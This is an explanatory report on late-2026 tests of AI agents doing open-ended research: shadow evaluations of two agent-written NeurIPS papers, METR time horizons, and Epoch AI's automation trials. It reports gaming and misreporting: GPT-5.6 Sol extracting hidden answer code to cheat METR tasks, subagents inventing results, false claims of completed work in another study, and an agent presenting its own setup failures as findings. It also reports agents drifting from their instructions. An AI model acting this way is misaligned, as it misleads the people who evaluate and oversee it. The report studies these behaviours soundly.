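Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a team that included David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas of language models, meaning stable patterns of behaviour such as cheerfulness or caution. Training a model further on cheerful text changes its weights from θ₀ to θ₁, and the difference d = θ₁ − θ₀ is a direction in the space of all possible weights. If such directions behave well, a developer could mix them:

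θ = θ₀ + 0.5 · d_cheerful + 1.0 · d_formal

This would give a fully formal and mildly cheerful model. The agent had to find a way to shift a model's behaviour by changing its weights, gather evidence on whether the directions are independent and can be combined, and test at least one behaviour it had not trained for.

The other paper, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. For example, it can take the records of 500 patients with known diagnoses and 100 without, and predict the missing diagnoses in one pass, with no further training. If the 100 patients differ from the 500, its accuracy can fall without warning.

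The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when the model's accuracy drops, but not when the data change harmlessly, such as when new patients are older but may be just as easy to diagnose. The alarm could use the model's internal workings but not the correct answers for the new cases, which are often unavailable when needed. The agent also had to show why its method depended on this type of model, since a general-purpose alarm would not have answered the question.

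### Six days, $3,000 and three interventions

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had a virtual machine, access to the open web, $3,000 of model credit, rented graphics processors and, in the end, six days. Each agent could check its spending and remaining time at any time, keep a research log and start subagents.

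The agents could have their papers reviewed by several AI tools. One was a subagent that was given only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, to a similar tool from Carnegie Mellon University, and to refine.ink, a paid service for which each agent had one $60 credit.

In pilot runs, agents settled on an approach too early. Kirgis and colleagues therefore told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

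People intervened three times:

- They patched a fault in OpenClaw that crashed sessions. The patch restarted the agent with a short note and a pointer to its files, which happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run.
- They extended the deadline from 120 to 144 hours. Both agents had handed in drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject", with lists of what they would do if they had more time.
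- They asked for a more readable rewrite, because the first versions were almost impossible to follow.

None of this help concerned the research itself, and the extra day was meant to show the agents at their best.

### Two rejections

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
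| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

An overall score of 4 is a borderline acceptance, so neither paper came close to being accepted. Twelve of the study's collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance beforehand, and their median estimate was 30 percent.

The agents handled the engineering better than the collaborators had expected. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their own computing environments, fetched reviews by email and compiled complete papers. The OpenClaw fault was the only technical obstacle they could not overcome. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix. Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

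The graders also valued a few minor findings. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The Personas agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. Africa called this significant because it went against expectations, but also suspected that the agent failed to produce bad behaviour largely because its training sets were small and homemade.

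The one result Nguyen respected in the TabPFN paper was that an alarm beat two published methods, Detectron and D3M, though only on artificial data. The alarm scored 0.76 there, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On real data it scored 0.60, and the agent did not compare it with the published methods. The agent had also written its own version of D3M, although the original code was public. According to Nguyen, the alarm was either identical to one earlier method or part of another.

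### From six ideas to a negative result

In the TabPFN run, a reasonable start led to a rejected paper. The agent considered six approaches, most of which would have used a warning sign from inside the model. It tested each on small or artificial datasets and had rejected them all within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that the desired alarm was impossible.

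The agent then worked on that paper for days. Four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the problem. It sent its first draft to the AI reviewers and went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in "Weak Reject". When it repeated the experiments on a second model, the results seemed to overturn the negative result, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It finished 3.5 hours before the original deadline. After the deadline was extended, it revised the paper further and submitted the final version with two hours left and 59 percent of its model credit unspent. It received another "Weak Reject".

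The paper made two negative claims. One was that no alarm can detect a change in the relationship between the data and the correct answers if the data themselves look the same. This is true, but it follows from the definitions. The probability of seeing a case x with the answer y is

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The alarm gets the new cases without their answers, so its input depends only on p(x). If only p(y | x) changes, the input has the same distribution as before, and no method could detect the change from it.

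The other claim was that the model's internal signals offer no advantage over methods that ignore them. This would have been interesting, but the agent had tested only a handful of signals. Nguyen called the conclusion "a huge leap" and a "proof by example". In Nguyen's experience these signals don't work, so the experiments may well have been right about them, but they could not rule out signals the agent had not tried.

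The order of the tests made this outcome more likely. Kirgis and colleagues note that the agents always began with their most ambitious hypothesis. If a small test would detect a sound idea's benefit only 40 percent of the time, an agent that tests the idea once and moves on has a 60 percent chance of discarding it. If every idea gets the same weak test, the agent discards the most ambitious ones first and is left with less ambitious ones.

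### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and identified five kinds of failure, all of which appeared in both runs.

The Personas agent misjudged the standard its research had to meet. It based its study on five traits it had picked itself: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. The results did not carry over when it expanded the set to ten. It measured a trait mainly by counting words from a list. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the count goes up even if nothing else about its persona has changed. Africa called the measure potentially circular and wanted a principled set of traits, such as the five dimensions that psychologists use to describe personality. The agent's own reviewer was also too generous, mostly returning "Weak Reject" for work that the human graders rejected outright. This may have made small repairs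 look sufficient.

**Uncreative responses to criticism.** The first blind review of the Personas agent's draft scored it 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. One of them compared the paper's method with a rival that steers a model by changing its internal activations instead of its weights. Giving the rival the same training budget overturned the paper's main claim. A researcher might then have looked for something that only the weight-based method can do, as Africa's review asked. The agent instead narrowed its claims and added caveats. Africa observed during the run that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

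The agents had been told about most of these problems. Their final self-reviews contained many of the same criticisms as the human reviews:

| Human grader's criticism | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|
| The traits look hand-picked | The traits are "the friendliest possible case" |
| Counting words may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
| A few failed signals do not prove that none can work | Six hand-designed statistics do not establish that there is no advantage |
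| The method copies earlier work | The method is "off-the-shelf" and the result mostly confirms what people already believed |

In the self-reviews, however, the serious objections appeared among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also trusted the Stanford tool too much. It recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports, although every other reviewer was far more negative. The same tool barely separated accepted from rejected conference papers in the ResearchArena study.

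Kirgis and colleagues see a gap here between judging research and producing it. If AI reviewers can recognise poor research, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents. But both papers were poor, and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right both times. Testing the reviewers properly would require some good papers too.

**Neither agent threw out its approach and started again**, even after days of bad reviews, though the agents often went back a step to repeat an experiment or add a check. The agent in the Personas run came closest when it spent nine hours of the run's extra day testing a new method. The method failed, and there was no time left to test another.

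The scaffold allowed an agent to restart by giving a subagent the original question and none of the failed work, but the agents used subagents mostly for other jobs. Fresh starts are automatic in the Stateless Language Agents scaffold, whereas in this one the agent had to recognise on its own that it needed one. Lee and colleagues later found insufficient backtracking in 34 of the 64 research logs they inspected.

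**Poor use of time and money.** The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods. After five hours, the first method had produced some basic positive results, and the agent dropped the other two without testing them. It used just over a third of its model credit in the whole run. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human writing how long research takes, and underestimate how much an agent can do in a few hours. With seven hours left, an agent could run and write up another round of experiments, even though a person might only polish the paper in that time.

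**Drift from instructions.** Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit by running onto a tenth page, which would have meant rejection at NeurIPS before review. Only one of the agents used its refine.ink credit. Both agents acknowledged the rules on exploration early in the run and later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to compaction.

The drift from instructions should be the easiest of the five to fix. A short program can count pages and reject a paper with a tenth page. The exploration rule is harder to enforce, because a scaffold that makes an agent wait 48 hours before writing still can't ensure that the agent uses the time well.

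The failures also made one another worse. With better judgment about the standard it had to meet, the TabPFN agent might have distrusted its small tests, and with a better sense of time, it would have known that it had time for larger ones. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions. These explanations suggest different remedies, since a forced restart might help an agent that is locked in but would not help one that lacks ideas.

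### No deliberate misreporting

Kirgis and colleagues read the model calls and the code, and found no sign that either agent had hidden experiments or invented data to make its weak results look stronger. Both agents began with attractive claims and gave them up when the evidence contradicted them. Seven collaborators had expected the agents to select favourable results. Nguyen, who gave the lowest possible grade, praised the paper's honesty about its limitations.

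Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent, which had been instructed to double-check their work, caught every case. In one run, an agent saved an access token in its code repository, which is a security risk if anyone else can read the repository.

The set-up may explain much of this good record. Lee and colleagues tested the same model, Opus 4.8, in another scaffold on problems from the natural sciences and other fields, and found false claims of completed work in 9 of its 15 papers. They checked each paper against a detailed list of requirements, so they may have caught smaller discrepancies. In the shadow evaluations, the instruction to double-check and the freedom to report a negative result may also have helped. Lee and colleagues' agents had to meet specific scientific targets, which gives an agent more reason to overstate what it has done.

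### GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model as scaffold engineer

The fault may have lain with OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold its developer built for it, with the same time and money. They also wrapped Codex in an outer loop so that the agent couldn't fail by stopping early. Whenever it stopped with budget left, another copy of the model reviewed the paper, and the loop sent the agent back to work with the review.

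This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money moving from one hypothesis to another and began to scale up a solution only when little was left, so its experiments were again too small. It had a few hundred dollars for writing, enough for only a couple of drafts. The paper had badly formatted figures, no appendices and no new contribution. Like the first agent, this one honestly reported a negative finding.

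It improved on the first run in one respect, by finding and using a real dataset in which the data had shifted. But an agent that spends too fast has the same planning problem as one that spends too little, and a loop that only prevents early stopping cannot help the agent that spends too fast.

More reasoning did help. In the two pilot runs, which used Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning switched off, the agents skimmed the literature and within a few days handed in unreadable papers that Kirgis and colleagues did not think were worth the graders' time. They tentatively conclude that more thinking within each model call may improve the results, but that giving the agents more days would not.

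After the pilots, they also gave Claude Fable 5 the results, the full agent log and OpenClaw's documentation, and asked it to repair the scaffold to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and replaced one rule of thumb with another, but did not address the main problems.

The same approach worked better for LongCat's scaffold and the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a verifier could show within hours whether a change had helped. Here, each trial would have taken days and cost up to $3,000, and experts would have had to read the result. A model that improves scaffolds by trial and error would therefore get little feedback.

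### Objections and replies

Two papers are a very small sample, so the grades alone are weak evidence of how often agents succeed. If agents could write an acceptable paper 30 percent of the time, as the collaborators' median forecast implied, they would still fail twice in a row 49 percent of the time. Two failures do not even rule out a success rate of 75 percent, which would produce them about 6 percent of the time. The logs are stronger evidence, because similar failures appeared in all five runs, including the pilots and the repeat with another model. Even so, both questions came from empirical machine learning, and agents may do better on questions that need less creativity.

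The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Africa remarked in passing that the agent's paper missed the point of the original, a criticism that a reviewer who had never seen the original could not have made. The graders had also co-authored the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor and that other experts can judge the published materials. In August those experts could do so only in part, because Kirgis and colleagues withheld the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs until the original paper became public. A better answer is that most of the criticisms don't depend on who made them. Anyone can count ten pages or see that the data were artificial, and an AI reviewer given only the PDF raised many of the same points.

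The agents also had to hand in a paper and could not instead report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards a negative result. The requirement could explain the kind of paper the agent wrote, but not why it stopped looking for a working alarm after 14 hours, when it could have searched for four more days and still had time to write.

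The agents also had only six days, while the original authors took months. But each agent worked on only one question from the original paper, the authors had helped set the budgets, and both OpenClaw agents left more than half of their model credit unused. The graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments, which more time would not have improved unless the agents used it differently.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), two of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive pace. Their doubts could have influenced which questions they chose, how they built the scaffold and what they noticed in the logs. They recruited collaborators with other views, recorded predictions in advance, and want people who disagree with them on the core team of future studies. They also deserve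 credit for reporting results that don't fit a sceptical view, such as the agents' engineering and honesty.

A further objection is that AI companies may not need agents to do this kind of research. If they can make rapid progress on scored tasks alone, a failure on open-ended ones matters less. Kapoor and Narayanan expect scored tasks to bring faster progress in areas such as efficiency, but not explosive progress overall, and they appeal to Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

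1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If 80 percent of the work goes a hundred times faster, the whole goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8, times faster. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on how much of AI research is open-ended in the relevant sense, which nobody knows. If that share were 2 percent instead of 20, the same speed-up would make the whole about 34 times faster.

Many critics blame the scaffold. One expert quoted in a Nature news report, republished in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), thought the system had too few guardrails and that a more constraining scaffold would solve part of the problem. Only one of the twelve collaborators had ruled out in advance that a better scaffold could prevent a failure. The repeat in Codex makes it unlikely that a simple defect in OpenClaw explains the results, and an earlier Opus model in OpenClaw had built and released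 an iPhone app on its own. But Kirgis and colleagues spent less effort adapting Codex, and neither scaffold forced the agent to restart after repeated rejections. A scaffold that did so would directly test whether the agents lacked ideas or just didn't go back unless forced to.

Stronger models might also do better. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's best model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They planned further runs with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on more papers, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a related test which suggests that the difficulty persists. Recent models tried to find a new training technique, and the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the gain from a human-written paper the models had never seen.

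## Outside tests of late-2026 models: task length and judgment

A shadow evaluation takes days of an expert's time for every paper, so it cannot easily track dozens of models over several years. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, has made the best-known attempt to do that. It measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In late 2026, METR and Epoch AI also tested new models on work that depends on judgment, and the models did much worse.

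### From human hours to a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.
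2. METR puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task, and a program scores the results. Human reviewers examine any runs that look like gaming the score.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

where t is the human time, H is the 50 percent horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = H, the fraction is 1/2.

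The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR means work like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

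The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An employee who knows the code might need far less time. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

### A working week, doubling every 3.6 months

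By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were barely hard enough to measure the best models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which an agent fails half the time, and this requires enough tasks that the agent fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

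Cheating makes the estimate even less certain. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in its standard ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such runs. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the agent with work it did not do, while counting it as a failure may hide an ability to do the task honestly.

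METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

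At that rate, a horizon of 40 hours would reach a working month in about seven months and a working year in about twenty. But the human times for the longest tasks are estimates, and the doubling time depends on the tasks and on the starting date:

| Models included | Set of tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days |
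| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days |
| November 2026 update | New | About 110 days |

The newest doubling time is roughly in line with other recent estimates and much shorter than the seven months METR first reported. The choice of tasks can greatly affect these estimates. For example, the move to Time Horizon 1.1 lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made growth since 2023 look considerably faster.

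### How far to trust the human times

METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exactly known, although that time may be based on one or two people or on a guess. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (November 29, 2026), ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

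The horizons changed much more. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, so a task that most people fail can look short if the few who succeed are fast. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, the range would be about 17 to 92 hours.

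The doubling time is less sensitive because it depends only on ratios. Suppose the horizon grows as

H(d) = H₀ · 2^(d / D)

where d is the date and D the doubling time. If every human time is too low by the same factor, H₀ changes but D does not.

If the error in tasks' labelled lengths grows with the length of the task, it would change the doubling time, D. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could cause such an error. Suppose the horizon seems to have grown from 1 hour to 16, which is four doublings, but an ordinary professional would need 32 hours for the tasks labelled 16 hours. The horizon would then have doubled five times in the same period, and the doubling time would be 20 percent shorter.

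The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but the assumption holds fairly well elsewhere. Extending time horizons from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's leading models are far beyond the easy range, so their recent doublings probably reflect more real progress than some of the early ones did.

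### How errors accumulate

Why should length matter so much? Agents often have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put it. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, the agent repairs a share r of its errors, and any error left unrepaired ruins the result. The chance of succeeding after n steps is then

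(1 − e · (1 − r))ⁿ

With e at 1 percent:

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right will usually fail at a task of 100 steps. If it made a tenth as many errors, or repaired nine in ten of them, it could manage tasks ten times as long. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it would double the agent's task horizon more than three times.

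Agents find it harder to repair mistakes than to notice them. In the logs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, noticing a mistake barely improved an agent's chances of success. Much research also lacks the software tests that force agents to correct their mistakes, so r is likely to be lower there even if agents make mistakes no more often.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but in those logs one wrong step made the next far more likely to be wrong. If errors come in bursts of five and affect 1 percent of steps overall, a new burst begins about once every 500 steps. About 82 percent of 100-step runs would then contain no errors, compared with the 37 percent the formula gives. The remaining runs would contain several errors, each building on the last.

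### The 80 percent horizon

The same reasoning gives a prediction that METR's published figures can test. Replace steps with time, and let the chance of a fatal error be the same in every minute of a task. Success then falls exponentially, as e^(−λt) for some constant failure rate λ. Since success is 1/2 at t = H, λ must be ln 2 / H, and so

success at length t = 2^(−t/H)

For an 80 percent success rate, set 2^(−t/H) = 0.8 and solve for t:

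t = H · log₂(1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.32 H

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. With a constant failure rate, the 80 percent horizon would have been 44 minutes, so GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than its 50 percent horizon would suggest.

METR's curve also predicts a higher chance of success on long tasks than the constant-rate formula does. The two horizons together imply a slope, β, of about 0.81. With that slope, METR's curve gives a 24 percent chance of success at four times the 50 percent horizon, while a constant failure rate gives 6 percent.

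The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have had the same outcome only 3 percent of the time.

Such a mixture flattens the curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 H on half the tasks and 0.38 H on the other half. Its overall success at length H is still 50 percent, but its 80 percent horizon drops to about 0.24 H because it fails many of the harder tasks even when they are short. On long tasks, the easier half keeps its overall success rate up.

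Errors in the human times would also flatten the curve, by grouping together tasks whose true lengths differ. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon, 25 minutes, falls in the range where Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty poorly, so a small change in the model's success rate could have moved that horizon a lot. The exact ratio of 0.18 therefore deserves little weight, but the all-or-nothing results are hard to explain without real differences between tasks.

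Whether an agent fails at random or consistently fails the same tasks affects which remedies will work. If failures were random, the agent could try again, and a verifier could pick the successful attempt. Retrying a task the agent always fails only adds expense, so an unsupervised agent would have to recognise such tasks and stop.

It also affects how much an agent with a 40-hour horizon can do reliably:

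| Required success rate | Task length with a constant failure rate | Task length if the curve has GPT-5's shape |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 7 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 9 minutes |

The last row is an extrapolation, and newer models may have differently shaped curves. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the horizon at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as at lower ones. People who cannot check an agent's work need a success rate much closer to 99 percent than to 50, so the 50 percent horizon greatly overstates the length of task they can hand over.

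### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

All these calculations assume a task with a clear definition of success. Companies improve models in coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. This method is harder to apply to decisions like choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. METR's November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgment.

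In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers graded. Wen and colleagues expect designing such evaluations to become the bottleneck in alignment research.

Published accounts of the result differ. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But it also reports that METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

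The last two statements can both be true if the bar is basic competence and a useful evaluation is one METR would want to run. A design can be clear and workable but measure something METR already knows. On this reading, models have improved quickly at the task but cannot yet replace the people who do it. Faisal's version is harder to reconcile with the rating for Opus 5.5, unless a borderline pass counts as a failure.

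In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) also used to evaluate Opus 5.5 in September. Research also requires judging arguments well, a skill the TabPFN agent lacked when it drew its sweeping negative conclusion.

A person's rating of an argument is a judgment, so a model that disagrees with the raters is not necessarily wrong. The test measures agreement with careful people, which is about the best standard available. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the METR report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the shadow evaluations, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

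### Three versions of Claude Mythos

METR also examines some models before release. Its reports on three versions of Claude Mythos show the same difference between scored and open-ended work.

In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks at the frontier of AI. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with the tasks it had.

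For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) added a test called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. The other tests included LMCA and Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. These tests only supplemented the main evidence. Anthropic provided that evidence, which consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had access to the model for ten working days and could see its reasoning.

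Mythos 5.2 followed later in September. METR (2026) considered it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of information from Anthropic and the model's strong performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

The speedrun result is relevant because it comes from real AI research, in which faster training lets a laboratory run more experiments. But like Karpathy's *autoresearch*, the speedrun gives the agent a score and a goal. A better result therefore shows that the model can find and implement training improvements, but not that it would have chosen to work on training speed.

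METR was not paid for the September evaluations, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summaries before METR approved the final text. Much of the evidence also came from Anthropic, so the details call for caution, though a company that wants to appear safe would have had little reason to exaggerate its model's capabilities. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has since studied Anthropic with far more internal data and estimated that AI capabilities there are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate.

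### Working with a better model

An agent that can't do research alone may still make a researcher much faster. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent estimated that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR sees reason to doubt gains of that size, since people may misjudge how they would have done without the tools.

In a pilot experiment, METR compared people's results instead of asking for their impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes how Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task, to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight:

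8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

Random assignment kept the better researchers from all choosing the better model, which would have inflated the result in an ordinary survey. The fixed task kept people from switching to different work, as they often do when they get better tools, which would have left no way to tell how long the old work would have taken.

The figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster Fable 5 makes a person who would otherwise have no AI. It also depends on how progress is spread over the task. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 31 in the first four hours and to 30 by the eighth. A Fable 5 user who reached 30 minutes after 4.4 hours would count as 1.8 times faster, even though the Opus 4.6 users' scripts took only about a minute longer to run at that point. On a task with steady progress, the same speed-up would mean a much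 larger difference in results.

The experiment counted only the time people spent actively working. If an agent can work longer before it needs attention, each human hour produces more, and this kind of experiment can detect that gain while a person is still in charge. It does not test how the agent would do without a person. The task also had an easily measured score, the time a script took to run, and the same gain may not apply to choosing a project or interpreting its results.

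### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the board game test, tested six models on 11 realistic tasks taken from its employees' regular work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics, coding, analysing data, planning research projects and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather the context and use the tools themselves, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

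Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A score of 100 would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. At 65, Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

The models may have met the easier requirements first, so a score of 65 percent also doesn't mean they are 65 percent of the way to meeting them all. Errors accumulate here too. If a piece of work has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 65 percent of the time, it meets all ten only about 1 percent of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would have to meet each one 93 percent of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but someone still has to find and fix the faults in work that has several small ones.

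The most revealing fault was in a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra designed and ran. Astra set the token limit for the tested models so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. As with the dead seedlings, the agent should have checked why data were missing before interpreting the results.

The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that depends on judgment or on picking up a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Even with many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with information, while the organisation's designer made a simple one.

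A later round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in that round met the standard for employees.

These tasks come from one organisation, whose staff wrote the requirements and know their own preferences well, so a model might satisfy a less particular employer sooner. The average also leaves out chart-making, which Epoch AI now partly automates in its daily work. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time. If the organisation keeps removing tasks as models master them, the average could stay well below 100 while AI takes over more of the work.

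## What people still do at OpenAI and Anthropic

The staff of OpenAI and Anthropic use agents for research more heavily than almost anyone else, and they can use models that the public cannot. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set in autumn 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

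Under this definition, a person still picks the question, specifies the task and directs the work. OpenAI plans to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. OpenAI is more cautious and describes even this system as working under human supervision, so neither goal is strictly unsupervised research.

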